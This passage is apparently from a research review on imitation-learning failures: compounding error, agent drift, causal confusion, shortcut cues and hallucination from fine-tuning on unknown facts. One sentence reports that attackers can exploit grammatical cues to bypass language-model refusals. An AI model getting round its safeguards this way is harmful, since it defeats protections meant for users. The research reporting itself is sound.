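With continuous actions, errors can compound far faster than quadratically. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems whose situations and actions are real numbers, such as positions and steering angles, under conditions that look safe. The demonstrator is deterministic and responds smoothly to the situation. The system is stable both with the demonstrator in control and with nobody in control, so the effect of a nudge dies away exponentially. The learner sees only recordings and does not know how the system responds to actions. Its policy must be smooth and depend only on the current situation, and any randomness in it must be the same in every situation.

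They construct a family of such tasks in which the following holds. With $n$ demonstrations, a learner can reduce its error on the demonstrator's situations to the order of some small number $\varepsilon_n$. Yet for every learning method that returns a policy of the permitted kind, there is a task in the family on which its expected extra cost in use is at least of order

$$\min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

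where $H$ is the number of steps, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how sharply curved the policy may be. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 11 for 50 steps, 131 for 100 and 17,000 for 200. The second term stops the guaranteed growth at a fixed level. Since the theorem restricts only the policy, it covers every way of learning from recordings, including those that use information about rewards.

The proof involves two systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other, and the recordings do not contain enough information to tell the systems apart. A learner that sent no commands would be safe in both systems, but it would not be imitating. A learner that imitates well therefore risks applying one demonstrator's actions to the other's system. If deviations then grow by 5% per step, an error of one millimeter becomes 13 centimeters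 after 100 steps.

In a simulation of one such system, a policy cloned with squared error drifted badly. Sending no commands caused larger errors at first but eventually outperformed every learned policy. Diffusion policies, which generate actions from random noise and can represent several alternatives, did better than the plain clone, and better still when they committed to four or eight actions at a time. Such policies fall outside the theorem's restrictions. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behavior cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, which is roughly what Pomerleau's shifted images achieved. But if the system may be unstable on its own, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

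The log-loss guarantee still holds because it relies on exact agreement. A language model that picks the demonstrator's token has made no error at that step that could grow later. A driver who steers at 12.01 degrees where the demonstrator chose 12.00 has picked a different action, and will do so at almost every step. For one simple class of functions, Simchowitz and colleagues show that $n$ exact samples are enough to predict an action to within about $1/n$, even though the expected rate of exact mismatches remains 100%. Rounding the actions to a finite set makes exact agreement possible again, but the rounding errors can themselves grow exponentially. Because language models choose from a finite vocabulary, this theorem is no reason to expect exponential drift in text.

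### Coding agents that move away from their teacher

Agents built on language models do drift from what was demonstrated, but it is harder to establish how far they drift and what effect this has. The most direct measurements come from *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which studied agents that fix bugs by searching through files, running commands and finally submitting a patch. A run can take up to 80 turns, and the agent's situation at each turn is the whole history of the run so far, including its own reasoning.

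To measure drift, Lauffer and colleagues took two students, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that other researchers had fine-tuned on successful runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in February 2025. They selected ten bugs and generated 50 runs with each model. A separate network converted the history at every turn into a list of 4,096 numbers representing its content. They then compared students and teacher using the Fréchet distance, which grows as two sets of points differ more in their centers or spread. This distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising steadily. The distance between different samples of the teacher's runs stayed very low throughout.

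The students clearly diverged from the teacher, even after training on its runs. It is less clear whether earlier departures caused later ones. Each history contains everything that came before, so the distance between the histories might grow even if a student differed from its teacher by the same amount at every turn. A student that diverged also didn't necessarily fail, since some bugs have several good fixes.

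The experiment on corrections is a better test of whether drift does harm. In on-policy expert corrections, the student starts on a bug and the teacher takes over at a random point in the first 30 turns, without being told that another model wrote the earlier steps. If the final patch passes the tests, the student trains on the teacher's part of the run. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the teacher found and fixed it. The theory favors DAgger when mistakes are recoverable, as these are. Unlike DAgger, this method lets the teacher finish the run, so the later turns again consist of situations the teacher created.

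Lauffer and colleagues tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The 32-billion-parameter student, already fine-tuned on 2,000 of the teacher's runs, solved 31.2%. Further training on an even mixture of corrections and complete teacher runs, 1,922 in total, raised this to 39.0%. That was 23 more problems than the same student solved after training on 2,000 complete teacher runs instead. Adding about 1,000 more complete runs to the mixture gave the best result, 40.0%. These gains suggest that demonstrations in situations the student itself reached teach it something that ordinary demonstrations don't, although sampling error alone is about two percentage points for each score.

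If drift is the reason, corrections that begin later in a run should help more, because the student has had longer to stray. The researchers tested this with three sets of equal size. Handing over in turns 0 to 6 led to a score of 31%, in turns 7 to 15 to 32.4%, and in turns 16 to 30 to 32.6%. The scores rise in the predicted order, but the highest and lowest differ by about eight problems.

Corrections made the agent better at fixing bugs, but there is no sign that they reduced its looping more than ordinary demonstrations did. Looping looks like a typical effect of drift. An agent that repeats a command creates a history full of repetition, which makes another repetition more likely, especially if causal confusion has taught it to predict each action from the last. GPT-5, acting as judge, sorted the failed runs by cause. About four in five had ended with a patch that didn't work. Among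 the student's failed runs without a patch, 58% were stuck in a loop. The share was 50% after training on 3,000 more complete teacher runs and 54% after training on the best mixture with corrections. With only about 55 such runs in each of the last two groups, these shares are practically the same.

Some loops also came from the training data. A few of the runs that had passed all the tests repeated the same action three times in a row or contained at least 20 consecutive commands to read files. These runs made up 8.5% of the corrections collected for the smaller student. Training without them raised the student's score on another version of the benchmark from 13.3% to 17%, while training with them lowered it to 11%. A loop in a fine-tuned agent may therefore be an imitation of a few bad examples, amplified by drift or by the training itself, rather than new behavior.

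### Web agents and the notes they leave themselves

Browsing agents can carry a mistake forward less visibly, in their plans and notes. In Ishmam and Marino's setup, the agent sees only the current page and its own earlier responses, which contain its plan and notes. If it forgets to write down an order number, the page showing the number may be gone by the time the agent needs it. DAgger would correct the wrong click but leave the faulty plan and notes in place to mislead the agent later.

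WebKD therefore has the teacher edit the student's failures. A student first learns from the teacher's successful sessions and then attempts the training tasks itself. The teacher reads each failed session, looks for the earliest step that led to the failure, and rewrites the student's reasoning, plan, notes and action from there on. It writes in the student's own style because the student assigns very low probability to the teacher's normal wording. The high loss on that wording would otherwise dominate training, while the tokens that fix the mistake contribute only a few percent of the loss. On TimeWarp, a benchmark of web tasks, students trained this way outperformed those trained by behavior cloning, reinforcement learning and other forms of teacher editing, with gains of about 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points.

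WebKD's gain over behavior cloning is consistent with the idea that student models need help in situations their own actions create. But we can't attribute all of the gain to reduced drift, because WebKD also changes the style of the demonstrations and how much weight training gives to different parts of a response.

### Which new behaviors need a run-up

Drift is a good explanation for behavior that builds up over a rollout, such as karts sliding off a track, players getting stuck against a wall and agents pursuing an early wrong guess for dozens of turns. It explains how a model reaches an unfamiliar situation but not what the model will do there. The cloned Mario player stood still in such a situation, but a language model can draw on everything it learned in pretraining, and its response may be sensible, repetitive or harmful.

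This view cannot explain a changed first reply to an unrelated question, because the model has not yet written anything that could cause drift. The quadratic bound does not apply either, because its error rate covers only situations that the demonstrator met. If the reply opens with a hostile sentence, drift may make the rest of it worse, but something else must have produced the opening.

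## The view that imitators learn the wrong cues

Researchers who study causal confusion think the problem often starts before any drift, when the model learns to rely on a cue that accompanies the demonstrator's actions but doesn't cause them. The model then makes mistakes when the cue and the right action no longer occur together.

### The brake light

The standard example is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019). Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, including an indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images without the dashboard. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the indicator is on, although the indicator is an effect of braking.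 When a pedestrian steps into the road, the indicator is still off, so the car doesn't brake.

De Haan and colleagues draw this as a causal diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects. Some variables in the state at time $t$, such as the pedestrian's position, have an arrow to the driver's action $A^t$, and others, such as the brake light, do not. The previous state and action, together called $Z^t$, influence all the variables in the current state. If the driver braked for a pedestrian a moment ago, the light is now on and the pedestrian is probably still there, so the driver brakes again. The light and the braking occur together because both depend on $Z^t$.

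Suppose the driver brakes in 10% of all frames, but in 95% of the frames in which the light is on. Then $p(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on}) = 0.95$. If an experimenter switches the light on at random moments, the driver ignores it and brakes as often as usual, so $p(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on})) = 0.10$, where $do$ marks a variable set from outside. A cloned driver needs to learn the second probability, because its own actions now control the light. If it learns the first instead, the error won't show up in held-out loss, because the light follows the human driver's braking in the held-out recordings too.

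### Extra information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues tested this on several simple control tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and Pong, the Atari game. For each task, they trained identical networks on two versions of the same demonstrations. One version included the demonstrator's previous action, either as an additional number in the state or as a small symbol on the screen. The other replaced that number with random noise or left the screen unchanged.

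When the imitator did not receive the previous action as input, its reward approached the demonstrator's as the dataset grew. Imitators that received it needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. In Pong, the network that received the previous action had the lower held-out loss but got less reward.

In these experiments, the researchers added the misleading cue themselves. For a more natural case, they cite *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which Wang, Devin and colleagues trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The networks received the view from the car and a computed overhead view, which in some versions included the car's recent positions. The overhead view either turned with the car or kept north at the top.

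| Overhead view | Recent positions | Held-out log loss | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

The original table calls the loss "perplexity", but the values are cross-entropies, since a perplexity cannot be below 1. When the view turned with the car, adding the position history reduced the loss by 16% but also reduced the distance driven between interventions by 46%. The second pair of runs shows the same pattern, although collision counts varied greatly from run to run. Wang and colleagues attributed the worse driving to overfitting to the demonstrator's data. They did not test whether the networks with history were copying past actions, so the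 results are consistent with causal confusion but do not establish it as the cause.

### Searching for the true causes

De Haan and colleagues propose finding out which inputs the demonstrator responded to. Each of the $n$ inputs may or may not be a cause of the demonstrator's actions, so there are $2^n$ candidate causal diagrams. They train a single network to cover all of them, giving it a random mask that hides some of the inputs, along with the inputs that remain. After training, each mask yields the policy that would be right if only the visible inputs mattered.

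The learner can then look for the correct mask by asking the demonstrator what to do in situations where the masked policies disagree most. If no demonstrator is available, it runs policies with different masks, records the total reward of each run and uses linear regression to estimate how much each input helps. This avoids trying all $2^n$ masks, because the regression estimates only one weight per input. On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of runs were enough to recover most of the lost reward and identify the correct inputs.

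The learner can't identify the true causes of the demonstrator's actions from recordings alone. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the demonstrator's current action. The two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits, so the misleading cue looked more informative than one of them. When de Haan and colleagues accounted for the preceding moment, all three values fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of the inputs was a cause. The learner therefore needs to question a demonstrator or measure a reward, and ordinary SFT allows neither.

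The method also assumes that each input represents a separate feature of the world. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first had to compress the screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat. Questioning the demonstrator did not help in these games. Larger inputs make an exhaustive search infeasible. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds a similar search into a robot policy whose encoder turns an image into 153,600 numbers. *GABRIL* (2025) avoids the search by using records of where people looked to guide the imitator's attention.

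### Cars that don't restart

The clearest practical case is the *inertia problem*, which Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) describe in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their network took the current camera image and the car's speed as input. In the training recordings, a car that was still at one moment was nearly always still at the next, so the network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. It then stopped too often and had difficulty starting again.

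Researchers trained a driving network on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving. With more data, a larger share of test drives failed because the car stood still. Making the network also predict the car's speed from the image encouraged it to use visual signs of whether the car should be moving. This raised the success rate in a new town with new weather from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still failed to restart.

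Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the general pattern the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when a demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and the imitator can infer the previous action from its observations.

A policy that copies its last action can have a lower loss than one that responds to the traffic light. For example, a recording of 200 frames might show a car waiting at a red light and driving off when it turns green. A policy that gives a probability of 0.99 to repeating the last action is wrong in one frame, and its average log loss is 0.033. A policy that uses the traffic light and gives the correct action a probability of 0.95 in every frame has a loss of 0.051. On the road, however, the copying policy would wait at the light forever. A network could combine the two cues, but once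 it copies, using the light can reduce its loss by at most 0.033.

Wen and colleagues trained a small network to detect copying by predicting a policy's next action from its previous nine. If a clone's actions are easier to predict than the demonstrator's, the clone is repeating itself too much. The clone's actions were easier to predict in all six simulated robot tasks, and in Hopper the prediction error for the clone was about one-eighth of that for the demonstrator. One simulated walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement. Clones whose actions were more predictable relative to the demonstrator's tended to earn less reward.

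One remedy trains the imitator against a second network that tries to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal representation. The imitator learns to remove information about the previous action, except what also helps determine the next one. This more than doubled the average reward in a walking task, from 592 to 1,296, without questioning the demonstrator or using trial runs. It works because the researchers already knew which cue was misleading. It did not significantly improve results when the inputs were images.

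### Is the problem really causal?

Spencer and colleagues accept the observations but reject the causal explanation. In the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, the imitator could observe all the relevant variables, so there was no hidden common cause. The two probabilities in the brake-light example differ only if we consider the light alone. If we also consider the road, the probability is the same whether someone observed the light or switched it on.

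The recordings also include moments when the road has just cleared and the driver releases the brake while the light is still on. With enough such moments and a flexible enough network, predicting from the road gives a lower log loss than predicting from the light, just as one French-speaking member would have broken the tie in the library example. On this account, the imitator errs because it has too little varied data or too limited a model, and feedback from its own actions makes the errors worse.

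Spencer and colleagues agree that a truly hidden cause of the demonstrator's actions could harm the imitator even with unlimited data. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) describes a lasting bias of this kind when the imitator has only noisy measurements of what the demonstrator reacted to.

If Spencer and colleagues are right, more varied demonstrations should fix the problem. More data made the cars drive worse in the inertia experiments, but it added little variety. All the recordings came from one simulated town with 2.9 kilometers of road, so the extra hours added many more frames of waiting and few new situations.

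Recent work with real robots supports their account. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested robots on four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key without opening the same one twice. Robots given only current observations succeeded in 14.4% of attempts on average, and robots also given past observations succeeded in 12.8%. The difference is negligible, although the history should have helped a great deal. On a task of moving marshmallows, adding the history lowered the success rate from 40% to 25%. The robot sometimes made the motions of dropping marshmallows when its gripper was empty, as if replaying a demonstration.

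In another experiment, a simulated robot had to type a seven-digit password. Mark and colleagues trained its network to track how many buttons it had pressed, which is exactly the information the task requires. The network's count became more accurate on new demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts the count's accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate from 56% to 19%. The network had apparently learned to count in a way that worked only for histories like the demonstrator's.

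Mark and colleagues conclude that demonstrations cover too few of the histories a robot can produce. On a mug-swapping task, adding demonstrations at first made the robot that saw its history perform worse, but with enough of them it did as well as one using their method, which shows the robot only a few key moments from the past.

Even among robots, not all imitators copy their previous actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of the predictability test to newer policies. Older policies that predict a single action did copy too much, but in diffusion policies the link between successive actions was only a tenth to a hundredth as strong as in the demonstrations. Torne and colleagues improved the diffusion policies by training them to predict their past actions as well, almost the opposite of what Wen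 and colleagues had done.

It is unclear how much of that improvement came from predicting past actions. According to *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), part of it came from freezing the network that processes images, which Torne and colleagues did to save computation. Mark and colleagues found that freezing this network made their policies substantially worse.

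### Cues that mislead from the first action

Copying the past does most of its harm after a policy has made a mistake, so it is hard to separate from drift. Other cues cause errors immediately. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0, a robot policy already trained on a large dataset, on two sets of demonstrations. In one set, the camera was always in position A and the instruction was always C. In the other, the camera was in position B and the instruction was D. When they gave the robot instruction D with the camera in position A, it carried out C, because it had learned to go by the camera position and ignore the instruction.

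Xing and colleagues also calculate how strongly such cues tie together in a dataset made up of two equal parts that share no camera positions and no tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between camera position and task is

$$\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ is the total variety within the two parts, in bits, adding up the entropies of the camera positions and the tasks. With one position and one task in each part, $C = 0$ and the association is 1, so the camera position reveals the task completely. With eight equally common positions and eight equally common tasks in each part, in all combinations, $C = 12$ and the association falls to 0.25. Collecting more recordings of the same positions and tasks leaves it unchanged.

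This is prompt shift, and the robot's extensive earlier training did not protect it from the effects. Both points make this result more relevant to language models than the one about cars that failed to restart.

### Fixed instructions in fine-tuning data

Language models can make a similar mistake. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, fine-tuned models to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In every training prompt, the allowed answers were "Up", "Down", "Left" and "Right". The test prompts used new names for the same actions, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

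Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles with the original names and none with the new ones. To find out why, Lin and colleagues set up a "fake" test in which the prompt specified numbers but the game accepted only the old words. The model solved 93% of these puzzles. It could still play, but it kept using the old words from training despite the instructions.

The researchers then gave the actions different random names in each training example and explained the names in the prompt. The model's success rate with new names rose to between 84% and 92%, while its score with the original names fell only from 98% to 91%. Its score on the fake test dropped to zero, as it should for a model that follows its instructions. Llama-3.1-8B gave nearly the same results.

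Early in fine-tuning, the models often used the new names, but further SFT suppressed this ability. Varied prompts solved this problem but did not help Qwen with larger grids or additional boxes, where its scores were slightly lower than before.

In Sokoban, the model ignores a relevant cue that never varied in training, whereas in the brake-light example of causal confusion, it relies on an irrelevant cue that varies with the right action. Both failures arise because the demonstrations fit two rules, as in the library example. In Sokoban, the rules are "answer 'Up' to move up" and "answer with whatever name the prompt gives to moving up".

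### Planted cues

Some experimenters have planted a misleading cue in training data and measured how much a language model relies on it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had one of the two highest ratings. The test data reversed this relationship, and the model was less accurate than one trained without the cue. Telling the model during training to rely on the cue recovered most of the lost accuracy. The training prompts carried tags that made the cue easier to notice, so the experiment shows that a model can pick up such a cue but not how often this would happen with ordinary data.

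*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of correlations planted in facts about invented people, using models with 100 million to one billion parameters. The models' training included examples of answering "I don't know" about people they had not seen. The stronger the correlations, the fewer facts the models recalled correctly and the less often they declined to answer. A misleading cue can therefore make a model answer the kind of question that its training examples showed it declining.

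Ordinary instruction data may contain such cues without anyone planting them. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on associations between the grammatical form of a request and its subject, and that an attacker can exploit this to bypass refusals. The evidence is weaker for the largest models tested, GPT-4o and Llama-4. The researchers call their explanation for these models speculative because they cannot confirm that the models were trained on the instruction collection in question.

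### Do language models copy themselves?

A language model's earlier output is part of its input, so the conditions for the copycat problem seem to be present. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) finds that, in multi-turn conversations, models tend to stick to their earlier reasoning even when new information has made it obsolete. They stuck to good and bad reasoning about equally strongly, and most failures could be traced to earlier responses.

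In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) similarly find that agents imitate their own previous responses. In identical situations, agents did this more when they had a longer history in view. Performance improved when the researchers trained models to prefer the responses the models had given with less history.

This resembles the copycat problem, but SFT may not cause it. Wan and colleagues attribute the behavior to language models' useful ability to continue a pattern after seeing a few examples in the prompt. An agent's own earlier responses look like such examples. If they are right, the tendency comes largely from pretraining, and fine-tuning could strengthen it, weaken it or leave it unchanged.

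Wen and colleagues' test could help settle this. An experimenter would measure how well an agent's previous commands predict its next one, before and after SFT, and compare both results with the teacher's. If fine-tuning on the teacher's runs made the agent more predictable than the teacher, SFT would be a likely cause. The fine-tuned coding agents' repetitive loops are not enough to show this, since some of those loops were already in the training data.

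Text also differs from driving in that the first half of a sentence determines how its author finishes it, whereas the brake light never gives the driver a reason to brake. Hiding its earlier words from a language model would make the model useless, so a remedy has to separate continuing for good reasons from continuing out of habit.

Even when language models learn the wrong cues, they mostly repeat demonstrated behavior in the wrong situations. The stationary car, the robot that carried out the other instruction and the Sokoban player that answered "Up" all did things their demonstrators had done. Causal confusion by itself doesn't explain why a model trained on insecure code expresses hostility toward people.

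*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to extend this view to behaviors absent from the training data. It treats the selection of training data as a common cause of the task the examples teach and the persona they seem to come from. A model that cannot separate the two learns both, and the persona then affects its answers to every prompt. This could explain behavior that no demonstration contains, but only if the pretrained model already associates that behavior with the persona.

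## The view that demonstrators act on knowledge the imitator lacks

Causal confusion involves cues that the imitator can see, but imitators can also go wrong because demonstrators often act on information missing from the recordings. An imitator that copies their actions without knowing their reasons has to guess. Some researchers trace hallucination, the confident statement of plausible falsehoods, to such guesses.

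### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two closed boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not how the expert knew.

An imitator that matches these recordings perfectly opens each box half the time, as the expert did. In half of its attempts, it finds a frog, which never happens in the demonstrations. The log-loss guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the demonstrator's choice depends only on what the learner can also observe.

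The imitator also draws a false conclusion from its own guess. Let $\theta$ be the number of the box with the prize and $a$ the number of the box that the imitator picks. In the recordings, the expert's choice always reveals where the prize is. A model of those recordings therefore updates on its own choice in the same way:

$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta\mid a)=1$$

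If the imitator happens to pick box 1, it then predicts with certainty that the prize is there, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The remedy is to treat the choice as an intervention, using the same $do$ notation as in the brake-light example. The imitator chose without knowing $\theta$, so its choice carries no information about $\theta$, and the probability of each arrangement stays at one half:

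$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)=\tfrac12$$

Only the last factor has changed. The imitator still has to guess, but it can now learn from what it finds in the box.

This matters more when the imitator has to choose repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If an imitator starts by playing machine 3 and wins nothing, the probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if the imitator counts its own choice as evidence, the choice first raises this probability to 60%, and the loss lowers it only to 33%, which leaves the imitator more confident in machine 3 than it was before playing.

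An imitator that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine in two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds. In one of those two runs, it played the same wrong machine 19 times and won only five times. An imitator that treated its choices as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each of its three runs.

The problem disappears if the imitator can observe $\theta$, because its own choice then adds no information and the two formulas agree. It nearly disappears if the observations are detailed enough to reveal $\theta$, which Ortega and colleagues think is often true in practice.

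Otherwise, training has to involve an expert who knows $\theta$. The learner makes a choice, the expert reveals what they would have done, and the loss depends on the probability the learner assigned to the expert's action. This resembles DAgger but serves a different purpose. DAgger's advantage over plain imitation shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, while hidden information causes an error that no amount of data or model capacity removes. SFT can't provide this training because it uses only recordings, which don't show what the expert would have done after the learner made a different choice.

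If a language model guesses a date in its first sentence, it may continue as if a well-informed author had written the date. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model should treat its own words as interventions and the user's words as evidence, a distinction that standard training doesn't make. Their only experiment used slot machines, so it doesn't show how much this self-delusion contributes to errors in text.

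### From boxes to facts

Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, applied similar reasoning to language models. If $h$ stands for the hidden information, a perfect imitator's distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_h P(h\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,h)$$

Drawing a response from this distribution is equivalent to guessing $h$ and then responding as if the guess were an observation. The imitator also asks for missing information only as often as the demonstrator did, although it needs to ask more often. The demonstrator's advantage can also be a skill. A person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, and a model that copies this habit will not use one when it needs to.

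The best-known version of the argument comes from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, which the technology site The Decoder summarized. Suppose a demonstration answers "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with "Sci-Fi". If the model learned this in pretraining, the demonstration teaches it to report what it knows. Another demonstration correctly gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If pretraining did not include this fact, the demonstration teaches the model to answer without knowing. The people who write demonstrations usually can't tell which of the two they are teaching.

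Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument and distinguished two possible effects of training a model on an answer it doesn't know. The model may simply memorize the answer, which does little harm, or it may generalize from the example and learn to make things up. Goldberg wrote that the argument "provably holds", but how much a model memorizes rather than generalizes is an empirical question. One reader objected in a comment that in OpenAI's InstructGPT study, supervised models had hallucinated less than both the pretrained models and those trained further with reinforcement learning.

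### Fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model. To find out what the model knew, they asked it many factual questions and collected 170 answers to each, using ten different prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, which was true of 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data.

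The harm depended on the length of training. When all the training facts were unknown, the model answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly if training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data. After 50 passes, when it had memorized every training answer, it scored 25.8%. On facts that the pretrained model, PaLM 2-S, had got right under all ten prompts, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Long training alone did not cause the drop, because a model trained on facts that PaLM 2-S had sometimes got right scored 43.6% at the best point and 43.2% after 50 passes.

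The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, which explains the delay. At the best stopping point, it had learned most of the known facts in mixed datasets but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones from the data barely changed its score. Across all runs, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model had learned.

These results support Schulman's advice to avoid training on unknown facts more clearly than they support his explanation. The models in the main experiment answered every question, so the researchers couldn't observe a growing willingness to answer without knowing. They observed worse answers, which could also mean that training had damaged the model's access to facts it had learned earlier. Gekhman and colleagues favor the explanation that the model learned to give ungrounded answers, because the harm spread to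 seven kinds of question that were not in the training data. For example, learning unknown locations of places could lead to more errors about who founded an organization. However, damage to the model's access to facts could also spread to other kinds of question.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation more directly. They reasoned that a model can reduce its loss on questions it can't answer by learning which answers usually go with such questions. Under log loss, the best such guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar training examples. The model should then make the same guess on unfamiliar questions after training.

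Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, separately on two datasets of multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In the first dataset, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, they were always B or C, in equal numbers, while the answers to familiar questions remained evenly spread. On familiar test questions, both models favored the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread, and the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C.

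In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues used trivia questions with short answers and trained three models:

1. The first saw the correct answer to every question.
2. The second saw "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions and correct answers to the rest.
3. The third saw "I don't know" equally often, but on questions chosen at random.

On unfamiliar test questions, the model trained only on correct answers gave more and more wrong answers, while the model that had seen "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions increasingly gave that response. The model with randomly placed refusals used them about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Where the models refused therefore depended on which training questions had "I don't know" as their answer, not on how often the phrase appeared.

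This is good evidence for Schulman's explanation, at least for short answers and a fairly small model. The model made false statements after training on demonstrations that contained only true ones, though it did copy the demonstrators' practice of answering every question with a specific name or date. The same thing happened in longer texts when Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to summarize films and books. Its summaries of obscure works were about as detailed as those of famous ones but contained more errors.

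Gekhman and colleagues also tried a remedy: replacing the answers to the unknown half of a mixed dataset with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, so about 36% of all its responses were correct and 22% were wrong. Without the change, 43% were correct and 57% were wrong. The remedy removed more than half of the errors but also some correct answers, and longer training stopped reducing accuracy on the questions the model answered.

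### A later replication

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, repeated the basic finding with invented facts, so that they could control what the models knew. They made up 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 2,000 of them in additional pretraining. Half of these then appeared in fine-tuning, and the other half served as the test. The remaining 1,000 people were new to the model.

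In each experiment, they replaced the known examples for one kind of fact, such as fields of study, with examples about the unknown people. Accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half, even though the model had learned all the test facts. Accuracy on other facts fell less. This happened after only three passes through the data, so the harm isn't limited to the very long training that Gekhman and colleagues used. Key experiments on three other models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, supported these results.

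A few unknown facts did much more harm when they were the only examples of their kind than when the dataset also contained known facts of the same kind. A dataset with a small share of unknown facts can therefore still do harm if those facts are concentrated in one subject.

Dang and colleagues also studied attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. After training on unknown facts, the models gave less weight to the person's name in the question. A training penalty that kept the attention mechanism's outputs close to their original values reduced the errors, which suggests the shift helped cause them. This fits the results of Kang and colleagues, because a model that barely uses the name can only give an answer that is typical of the question.

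The results from Dang and colleagues fit less well with the idea that the model learns a general policy of answering without knowledge. Such a policy should spread to any question whose answer the model doesn't know, whatever its wording, but the harm depended mostly on wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks that shared 89% of their tokens with the training task but had a different meaning, compared with 6.7% on tasks that had the same meaning but shared only 62% of their tokens.

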